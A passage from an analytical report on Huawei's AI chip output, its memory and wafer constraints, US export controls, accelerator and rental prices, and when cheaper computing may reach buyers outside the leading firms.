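The assumption about wafers is very generous. Some estimates put China's total at 1.4 million a month by then, and in 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, by far the largest producer, to reach only 490,000. The scenario also assumes that Huawei makes only the 980, whose specifications Epoch AI had to guess. It guessed the memory correctly, but its four-bit speed of 16 quadrillion operations a second was too low. That guess implies an eight-bit speed of 8 quadrillion, slightly above Huawei's new figure of 7.2 quadrillion.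 Using Huawei's eight-bit figure lowers the range to between 11 million and 16 million.

Even 18 million would be fewer than the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. Huawei would therefore be more than four years behind Nvidia in volume, even if nearly everything went well for it. That gap might not matter to buyers, since an 18-fold increase could affect Chinese prices regardless of Nvidia's output.

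### Smuggled memory and slower memory

HBM imports could increase Huawei's output sooner, but only if the quantities were very large. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. At $15 a gigabyte, the smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion, more than the whole world spent on HBM in 2025. Smuggling in only as much as Chinese factories supplied would be less far-fetched and would roughly double Huawei's output, to 2% of Nvidia's.

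The other option is to avoid HBM, as Huawei did with the 950PR. Huawei's new roadmap suggests that it will do this again with the 960PR, though Epoch AI saw no sign of this in the earlier roadmap. The 960PR has the same low ratio of bandwidth to memory capacity as the 950PR, at 12.5 gigabytes a second per gigabyte, compared with 33 for the 960DT. Huawei has not said what kind of memory the 960PR uses, but it is probably something close to LPDDR again.

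A million 960PRs in 2028 would add about a million H100-equivalents, as much as all of Huawei's Chinese HBM would support. To reach 10% of Nvidia's output, Huawei would need about nine million 960PRs and would probably run short of logic dies. The 950 and 960 use the same SMIC process, so the 960 probably needs about twice as much silicon, or four 400 mm² dies. At the illustrative 51 good dies per wafer and an 80% packaging yield, nine million chips would take about 880,000 wafers. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced capacity to reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, or 960,000 a year, but phones and other Chinese accelerators also need some of that capacity.

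Using slower memory can help Huawei increase its output severalfold, but the increase is limited because customers would also need enough chips with fast memory to generate answers.

### Better chips without EUV

SMIC can make its circuits denser with more multipatterning, but this slows production and may lower yields. Its next process, N+4, should fit about 20% more transistors into the same area. TSMC is improving too, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's.

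China would need its own EUV machines to escape this. In October 2026 罗夏 reported that the machines were still in development, and Epoch AI does not expect them to be ready for production until after 2030. TSMC needs one or two years to bring a finished fab to full output even with ASML's proven equipment, so a Chinese machine ready in 2031 would be unlikely to add much output before 2033.

Larger packages are the main way to make Huawei's next few chips faster. The 970 has 3.6 times the 950's planned eight-bit speed, and denser transistors explain only a factor of 1.2. The remaining factor of three has to come from more silicon or a better design. If it all comes from more silicon, each 970 will need about 2,400 mm² of logic, the area of six 950 dies.

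Packages with more pieces are also more likely to fail in assembly. A 950DT has two logic dies, two communication dies and probably four HBM stacks. If each piece had a 98% chance of being attached correctly, 85% of packages with eight pieces would work, but only 72% of those with 16. Each failure of a 16-piece package would also waste twice as many parts.

Larger packages also add little to the total supply of computing power. A wafer with enough dies for 25 of the 950s would have enough for eight or nine 970s. Computing power per wafer rises by only about 20%, and all of that gain comes from the denser process.

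### Very large linked systems

Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its newest supernode, the Atlas 950, links up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's rack has 72. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is most competitive in this area.

All the chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei achieved something similar with 384 chips, but not with 8,192. Its larger system has 64 chips in each rack, 16 racks in each group of 1,024 chips, and eight connected groups. Each chip can send about 1,000 gigabytes a second into this network, but data for a distant chip has to pass through several shared links, which may be congested.

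Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement. They contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. An operator can spread the experts over thousands of chips, so that each chip stores less. The chips then exchange huge numbers of tiny messages (Huawei says 96% of them are two bytes long), so the bandwidth of each link matters less than how quickly a chip can send the next message. The software still has to keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips.

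Large systems also use a lot of electricity. The Atlas 350 card draws up to 600 watts. If a 950DT draws the same, the chips in a full Atlas 950 use nearly five megawatts, not counting switches and cooling. The next system, the Atlas 960E, should use less. According to *Ascend 910*, it will match the Atlas 950's computing power with half as many chips and replace 48,000 optical modules with 5,500 devices mounted close to the processors. Huawei had earlier planned a 15,488-chip system for that generation, so it seems to have reconsidered the value of larger systems.

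The software is improving, but it still has few developers. Wang Tao said that Huawei's AI chips had 5,270 monthly active developers, according to AsiaOne. DeepSeek has released tools that let programmers use the same Python interface for Nvidia and Ascend chips, so they have less code to rewrite, according to 罗夏.

### Stacked logic

Huawei's main hope for denser chips after 2030 is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two or more layers of silicon bonded face to face. A signal can then take a short vertical path instead of a long one across the die, which saves power and lets the chip run faster. Huawei is using the method first in its phone processors. It reports that the 2026 Kirin has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor. It also reports 41% lower power use and a 13% higher top speed, but a phone cannot have both at once because they come from different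 settings.

The first Ascend chip with LogicFolding, the 990, is due in 2030. LogicFolding is much harder in an accelerator than in a phone processor because an accelerator uses hundreds of watts instead of about ten, and the heat from one layer has to pass through another. Accelerator dies are also larger, which lowers yield. At the defect density in the earlier Kirin example, 70% of phone dies work, so both dies work in 49% of stacks. With 800 mm² dies, both work in only 1 to 2% of stacks.

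Those percentages apply when a factory bonds whole wafers together before separating the dies. A factory can instead test the dies first and bond only the good ones, which avoids most of the waste but requires placing each die very precisely. China can still import the main machines for both methods. Besi is the leading maker of machines for bonding tested dies, and Epoch AI notes that China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. The United States controls some of the equipment needed for three or more layers.

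Huawei wants LogicFolding to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Its phone roadmap gives 400 million transistors per square millimetre for that year, but two layers of its current type of logic can hold only about 310 million, so Huawei will probably need a third layer or denser circuits. Nvidia's Feynman chips, expected in 2028, should stack two layers made on TSMC's 1.6 nm process, with a combined density of over 500 million transistors per square millimetre.

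A two-layer chip uses twice as much silicon as a single-layer chip of the same size, so stacking does not solve the supply problem. If SMIC's wafers are scarce in 2030, LogicFolding will give Huawei stronger accelerators but perhaps not many more of them.

### More favourable forecasts

Several analysts are more optimistic about China than Epoch AI, usually because they measure something else. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that Chinese chipmakers were likely to take a much larger share of the country's AI server market. That could easily happen even if Huawei made only 1% as much computing power as Nvidia, because Huawei's share of the Chinese market also rises when Nvidia's sales there fall.

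Morgan Stanley expects the Chinese AI chip market to reach 646 billion yuan by 2030, or about $96 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The forecast is for spending, so the market could reach that size without many chips if prices are high. At the September 2026 price of a 950DT, 646 billion yuan would buy about 2.6 million of them, or 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

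Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, also argues that better packaging, networking and software are narrowing the effective gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI says this is possible but has seen too little evidence from real workloads to count on it. Even if Chan is right and Huawei's systems come to achieve twice as large a share of their rated speed as Nvidia's, reversing the present difference, the gap in useful output in 2028 would still be about fiftyfold.

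Any real disagreement about volume would have to be about memory. In 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that China could easily make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates in which CXMT devotes only 20% of its wafers to HBM in 2028. If CXMT raised that share to 50% and could find the extra equipment, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM might reach 2.5 million H100-equivalents. CXMT would have to give up much of its ordinary memory production during a worldwide shortage, so Beijing might need to require the shift or pay for it.

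Bernstein's forecast that Chinese supply could exceed demand by 2028 is the hardest to reconcile with the others. For that to happen, demand would have to grow much more slowly than in 2026, when Huawei could not fill its orders, or supply would have to grow much faster than CXMT's plans suggest.

### Do export controls delay Chinese supply or speed it up?

Jensen Huang argues that export controls help China build a rival industry by pushing Nvidia's customers towards Huawei. According to 罗夏, Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that its trouble selling to Chinese data centres was helping competitors win customers and developers. The US government had allowed Nvidia to sell a few H200s in China since February, but they brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July.

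Nvidia would make a lot of money if the controls ended, so its view is not neutral, but good evidence supports part of it. Chinese companies preferred Nvidia when they had a choice, and every team that moves to Ascend helps Huawei improve its software. Huawei's sales and Cambricon's profits also pay for research that the two companies might not otherwise have been able to afford.

Patel and colleagues take the opposite view because Huawei could have made 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM, while Chinese memory would allow 300,000 or fewer. This comparison must overstate the effect of the controls, since 5 million 910Cs would need 640 million gigabytes of HBM, and Huawei would have had to win it from Nvidia and others when the manufacturers were already sold out. Still, Huawei spent heavily on foreign memory while it could, and even a fraction of the 640 million gigabytes would have greatly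 increased its output.

The two sides are partly discussing different controls. Huang's argument is mainly about finished chips, where stopping Nvidia's sales to China gives Huawei more customers. Patel and colleagues focus on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking machines, and restricting those leaves Huawei with fewer chips to sell. A government could accept both arguments and let Nvidia sell more chips to China while tightening the controls on HBM.

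Huang's side can reply that restrictions on parts also create an industry in the long run. CXMT would have found it much harder to sell its first HBM if Huawei had been free to buy from Samsung, and Chinese toolmakers would have had fewer customers. But Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway, and its resistance to the H20 in 2025 suggests that looser American rules might not have kept Chinese customers with Nvidia.

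Until about 2028, the controls on parts and machines very probably reduce Chinese supply on balance. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so extra customers cannot increase its output much until CXMT and SMIC expand. The longer-term effect is harder to judge. If the controls lead Chinese companies to make good HBM and EUV machines several years sooner, China could eventually produce more accelerators than it would have without them, but there is little chance of that before 2031.

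## How long other buyers may wait for cheap accelerators

Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's in performance, but a university or ministry on a fixed budget can make do with slower chips if it can get enough of them at a low enough price. The delays in volume and price therefore each need their own estimate.

### The delay in volume

Huawei is three to four years behind Nvidia in the volume of computing power it produces. Its expected output for 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents, which Nvidia now makes in two weeks. That output falls between Nvidia's totals for 2022 and 2023, which were about 270,000 and 1.1 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's quarterly sales data.

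The delay was a little shorter at the end of 2025. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Huawei's shipments in the last quarter of that year at 132,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia had passed that level two and a half years earlier, in the second quarter of 2023.

Huawei's lag behind Nvidia will probably grow, because Nvidia's output rose so fast after 2023. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028, five years after Nvidia did. Adding a million 960PRs would bring the total to about 2 million, which Nvidia passed in 2024. Even in the optimistic forecast for 2030, Huawei makes less than Nvidia does in 2026.

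Matching an earlier level of output would not restore earlier market conditions, because far more companies want accelerators now than in 2023, when Nvidia had already sold out of H100s.

### The delay in price

Suppose one buyer gets six times as much computing power per dollar as another, and the value on offer to the second buyer improves by the same factor every year. The second buyer reaches the first buyer's present position after

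years of delay = ln(price-performance gap) ÷ ln(yearly improvement factor)

The formula uses logarithms because the improvement compounds. If value improves by a factor of g each year, a dollar buys g^t times as much after t years, and the delay is the t at which g^t equals the gap. If g is 1.4, a sixfold gap takes 5.3 years to close and a twofold gap takes 2.1 years.

The best current estimate is that AI chips' performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year (90% interval 1.36 to 1.66). Epoch AI got this figure by dividing the rated performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them, then fitting a steady trend. Nvidia's GB300 delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which also works out to 49% a year over nine years.

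| Gap | Example | Years at 1.36 | Years at 1.49 | Years at 1.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ascend 950DT against B300, memory bandwidth | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2.5 | GB300 at Nvidia's price against Google's TPU v6e at cost | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 950DT against B300, eight-bit arithmetic | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 950DT against B300, four-bit arithmetic | 5.8 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | The same computing power at a tenth of the price | 7.5 | 5.8 | 4.5 |

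Buyers outside China also face a price delay, as the second row shows. Google designs its own TPUs and pays its manufacturing partners much less than Nvidia charges for a GPU. A company that buys GB300s at the usual price is therefore about two years behind Google in price, even if it gets them the year they are released. Epoch AI's figure leaves out what Google spends on design, so the true gap is smaller.

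Progress is much less steady than the formula assumes. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over. A twofold gap would take 12 years to close at 6% a year, but only one year at the later rate. Most of the gain came from new chip models, since the H100 price in Epoch AI's data fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

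Comparing the 950DT with older Nvidia chips gives a check on the table. At its September 2026 price of $37,300, a 950DT offers about 35% of the rated performance per dollar of an H100 bought in 2025. Nvidia's A100 already offered 63% of that H100's figure at the start of 2023. By this measure, the 950DT's buyers are more than three and a half years behind, which fits the table's estimates for arithmetic.

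Huawei's 960PR, due in the third quarter of 2027, could shorten the wait. It should do 8 quadrillion four-bit operations a second. If it cost about $23,800, twice the current price of a 950PR, it would match the B300's current arithmetic per dollar. It would still have only half the B300's memory bandwidth per dollar, and the 950PRs Huawei delivered were weaker than announced. But the formula may well overestimate the wait for customers who mainly need to process long prompts.

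In 2026, though, prices rose. Huawei told customers it was raising the price of the 950DT because components were in tight supply, according to The Straits Times, which also carried a Bloomberg report that Nvidia customers had received notice of price rises above 15%. As long as prices rise faster than chips improve, other buyers will have to wait longer for cheap accelerators.

### Renting

Few small buyers purchase accelerators. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for the rest of the world. Cloud companies rent some of the American share by the hour to customers in other countries.

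Renting accelerators became more expensive in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported early in the year that H100 rental prices had risen by 40%, and attributed the increase to a rush to rent them as use of Anthropic's Claude models grew rapidly. Open models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, added to demand, so the spread of cheap models can raise the price of the chips that run them.

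The table combines list prices from IntuitionLabs, a spot-market index cited by the investor Tunguz, and medians across 75 providers from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. All prices are per chip per hour.

| Offer | Earlier price | Later price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 from Lambda | $2.99 (2025) | $3.99 (October 2026) | +33% |
| H100 from Runpod | $3.29 (August 2026) | $3.99 (October 2026) | +21% |
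| H100 from Amazon, prepaid | $5.19 (August 2026) | $5.97 (October 2026) | +15% |
| B200, spot market | $2.31 (early March 2026) | $4.95 (six weeks later) | +114% |
| Median, chips from 2020–2023 | $1.35 (October 2024) | $1.60 (November 2026) | +19% |
| Median, older chips | $1.77 (October 2024) | $1.06 (November 2026) | −40% |

A university with a $100,000 grant could run eight H100s for 174 days at Lambda's 2025 prices, but for only 131 days at its October 2026 prices.

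Sarı also found that the median price for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 to $5.45 over the same two years. Much of that increase probably comes from a change in which chips were available, because hardly anyone could rent a B200 in October 2024. Tunguz's figures are for a single chip model, so they are better evidence that prices rose.

Newer chips can still be the better deal. After the spring surge, a B200 cost $4.95 an hour, compared with $3.15 for the previous generation's H200. But the B200 does more than twice as much arithmetic in that hour, so each calculation cost about a third less.

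Owners who use their chips constantly pay much less per hour than renters. A company that bought an H100 for $26,000 and uses it constantly for four years pays $0.74 an hour for the card. If the server, network, building and electricity double that, a customer renting at $3.99 an hour pays 2.7 times as much for the same chip. The renter is then two and a half years behind the owner in price, according to the formula. Renting still makes sense for occasional use, because a laboratory that needs one card for 1,000 hours a year would take six and a half years to spend $26,000 on rent.

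### Older chips and consumer cards

The H100 accelerator is four years old, but a card still cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, according to *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a guide from Spheron, which rents out H100s. Nvidia's customers paid about the same in 2023.

The owner of an H100 has little reason to sell it for less than the price of the card, because renting it out can earn back that price in one to two years, before running costs. An H100 that is busy 70% of the time earns about $13,500 a year at $2.20 an hour, the lowest rent Spheron found, and $24,500 at $3.99.

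Only chips from before 2020 became much cheaper to rent, and by November 2026 those were about seven years old or more. If the H100 follows the same pattern, it will become cheap around 2029.

Used accelerators could add substantially to supply when their owners sell them. Epoch AI's data imply that Nvidia sold about 3.6 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2024. If their owners sold a quarter of them in one year, the used market would gain 900,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Huawei's expected output for 2026.

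Owners will probably give up their A100s first. An A100 draws 400 watts for about a third of an H100's computing power, so A100s need nearly 1.3 kilowatts to match one H100, which draws 0.7. The electricity costs only a few cents an hour, but a data centre that cannot get more power has a good reason to use its supply for newer chips. In 2022 and 2023, Nvidia sold about a million A100s, including the A800 version for China, with the combined computing power of about 320,000 H100s.

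Consumer and workstation graphics cards avoid part of the shortage because they do not use HBM or CoWoS, but their memory is slower, and a single card can hold only a fairly small model. At four bits per weight, a model with 50 billion weights takes up 25 gigabytes, which fits on a 32-gigabyte card with some room left for the user's conversation. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes and would need at least 16 such cards, exchanging data over slow connections.

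Phones, laptops and small embedded computers can run even smaller models. A model with 8 billion four-bit weights takes up 4 gigabytes. A device that reads 100 gigabytes a second from its memory could generate at most 25 tokens a second with it, which is fast enough for one person. These devices need some of the same memory and advanced wafers as accelerators, so the shortage still affects them to some extent.

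### Chinese systems abroad

Huawei had no confirmed export sale of Ascend chips by late August 2026. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company tried to sell about 2,000 processors to customers in Southeast Asia and the Gulf in 2025. Huawei offered them only its second-best model because it was making too few 910Cs.

Huawei's offer to Egypt of 2,008 chips is better in quality but no larger. Most of the chips would train models, and 600, possibly older 910Bs, would run trained ones. Huawei proposed to finish the work in 12 months. Together, the chips would have the computing power of at most about 1,000 H100s, an amount Nvidia produces in less than half an hour.

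Malaysia could become a bigger customer. In September it was seriously considering Huawei hardware for a $494 million project to gain more control over national data, despite American opposition (Deccan Chronicle, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) identified the chip as the 910C, though the government had not announced a supplier. Half the budget would buy about 15,000 910Cs at the Chinese price of $16,400 each, equivalent to nearly 12,000 H100s. But Huawei makes the 910C with stockpiled foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026, so if Malaysia decides late, it may have to wait for a different chip.

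Huawei's regional cloud chief said in a June interview that the company was also considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). These plans all compete with domestic orders. DeepSeek's planned cluster of 160,000 chips is about 80 times the size of the Egyptian bid.

Chinese companies have made more progress in selling the output of their chips. The export cluster in Shantou sits beside the landing station of China Telecom's undersea cables, according to ServerNews. At September's price for a 950DT, the cluster's entire $150 million budget would have bought about 4,000 chips, the equivalent of 2,000 H100s. *Can China's "token factories" ease Southeast Asia's compute squeeze?* (富, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, presents such centres as a remedy for the region's shortage of computing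 power. It cites a survey in which nearly half of 330 companies in six Southeast Asian markets had moved past trials of AI.

Selling model outputs abroad avoids shipping scarce hardware, and customers do not have to adapt their software to Ascend. Huawei's overseas cloud service, open since 30 November, also lets customers train models. Huawei designed it to keep a training run going for 40 days and to recover from a failure within ten minutes, according to TechNode. But chips used for foreign customers are unavailable to Chinese companies, so these services will probably stay small or expensive until Huawei can fill its domestic orders.

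### Why useful AI arrives sooner than cheap chips

A buyer whose chips are four years behind is less than four years behind in what it can do with AI, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from smaller models and less computing.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of five to ten each year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) put the factor at about 13. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test was about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and fell to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

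With these factors in the formula, a sixfold price gap closes in about eight months if prices fall 13-fold a year, and in 13 months if they fall fivefold. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year, better chips alone would take four and a half years to close the same gap. Chips therefore account for a fairly small part of the decline. In the 13-fold case, the remaining factor of nearly nine has to come from better models, better software and lower margins.

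A buyer benefits from this only if it can get the better models. Many can, because some developers let anyone download their models' weights. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best of these models, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. A hospital in Kenya could in principle run it on rented H100s.

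Benchmarks may overstate how good the cheaper models are, since developers can train a model for a test without making it much better at ordinary work. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that much of the recent progress at the frontier has required more costly models. The best performance available can therefore become more expensive even as the price of matching last year's best falls quickly.

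The leading firms benefit from the same savings. If a model becomes ten times cheaper to run, a university can run ten times as many copies for the same money, and so can Google. The university gets a useful tool sooner, but Google can still run many more copies of it.

### What still needs a large fleet

Training a frontier model is the clearest case. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. If both used their chips equally well, a training run that took Colossus 2 three months would take Horinger about three and a half years. The 1,000 H100-equivalents in the Egyptian offer would take 25 years to do what 100,000 H100s could do in three months. A small cluster can still adapt an existing model to a local language or a particular task, which takes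 far less computing.

The other case is running agents in very large numbers. When SemiAnalysis measured an Nvidia rack, each chip produced 1,920 or 9,228 tokens a second, depending on the software, and each user received about 35. At that rate per agent, one chip could serve 55 to 264 agents at once, and a million agents would need roughly 3,800 to 18,000 chips.

A 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of the chips in that rack. If each one served half as many agents, a million agents would need about 7,600 to 36,000 950DTs, which would cost $280 million to $1.4 billion, not counting servers and buildings. By the same calculation, the 600 chips that Huawei offered Egypt for running models could serve 16,000 to 79,000 agents if they were all 950DTs and Huawei's software was as good as Nvidia's. That might be plenty for a few ministries but is far too little for a country of more than 100 million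 people.

Counting H100-equivalents may understate how fast this gap is growing. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while eight-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have more memory bandwidth and better links, which especially help agents, and the leading firms get those chips first.

### States and armed forces

The Egyptian tender covers military, surveillance and other government uses, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Washington's attempt to organise a rival bid for so few chips suggests that American officials care more about who supplies a foreign government's AI than about how much computing power is involved.

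Many military tasks need little computing power. A drone that recognises vehicles, or a translation device used in the field, needs a small model on a local chip so that it works even when the enemy jams communications. Such chips do not need HBM or a large data centre. An army can also download an open model and adapt it on a few dozen accelerators. A shortage of leading chips, or export controls on them, would therefore do little to stop states outside the leading group from using AI for these tasks.

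Other work needs thousands of accelerators, including training a frontier model without foreign help, searching a whole country's communications, and running very large numbers of agents to look for weaknesses in an opponent's software. A state with a few thousand chips can do some of this, but more slowly or on a smaller scale. In a conflict, an opponent with 20 times the computing power could try many more approaches in the same time, even if both sides used the same model.

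US allies also have an interest in how Washington divides scarce supply. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that when parts are short, making older Hopper chips such as the H200 for China means making fewer Blackwells for the United States and its allies, because both use much of the same memory, logic and packaging capacity. This argument is convincing for new production but applies less to H200s that Nvidia has already made. Selling those to China still keeps them from other buyers.

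Governments may accept poor value to keep control. Malaysia wants more control over its data, which sending it to Shantou would not provide, and a defence ministry would object even more strongly. American clouds are usually better value, but they depend on American policy, as the new licence requirements of November 2026 showed. Some states will therefore buy Ascend systems at prices a company would refuse, so those sales will be poor evidence that Chinese chips have become cheap.

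### When supply could become cheaper

Supply can reasonably be called cheaper once a buyer without a long-term contract can get the same work done for half of what it cost in late 2026. At the usual rate of improvement, that cost halves 1.7 years after better chips start reaching such buyers at normal prices. When those chips start arriving depends mostly on demand.

| Scenario | When prices halve | Main condition |
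|---|---|---|
| Early | 2027–2028 | Demand for AI falls, or nearly stops growing |
| Middle | 2029–2031 | Demand keeps growing, but more slowly than supply |
| Late | 2032 or later | Demand keeps up with new supply |

In the early scenario, chips become cheap without new factories. If investors lost confidence or AI companies could not pay their bills, cloud companies would have millions of chips and too few customers. An H100 and its cooling use perhaps eight cents' worth of electricity an hour, so an owner with debts would rather rent it out for $1 an hour than leave it idle. Prices could fall within months, since B200 rents doubled in only six weeks. Customers with long contracts would keep paying the old price for a while, but small buyers would benefit quickly, and owners might finally sell their older chips.

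If demand fell, TSMC and the memory makers would also delay new plants, as they have feared having to do, and buyers could face another shortage if demand recovered in 2029. Bernstein's forecast of a possible Chinese surplus by 2028 also fits this scenario.

Competition could bring a milder version of the early scenario. Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is more than twice what Huawei should make in the whole year. Google and Broadcom have begun selling TPUs directly to other companies. If enough TPUs reached the market, Nvidia might have to accept a lower margin, but it has little reason to do so while it can sell everything it makes.

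The middle scenario fits the construction dates best. If TSMC's new fabs narrow the gap in 2028 and 2029, as Wei expected in January 2026, and prices then take 1.7 years to halve, they would have halved by roughly 2030 or 2031. By then leading firms should also be replacing their H100s, and Huawei might be making more than 10 million H100-equivalents a year if nearly everything goes well for CXMT. This scenario depends on memory output keeping pace with logic and on enough of the new supply remaining outside long contracts. The second condition is doubtful because Samsung has reportedly committed 70% of its memory capacity until 2031.

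In the late scenario, AI stays so useful that buyers take all the chips the factories produce. Even if wafer capacity grew by 25% a year and demand by only 20%, the shortage could last until after 2034. Chinese makers could provide little relief before then if CXMT's yields stayed low and China's EUV machines arrived after 2030. Better models would still make AI cheaper for small buyers each year, but the chips needed to run those models would stay expensive.
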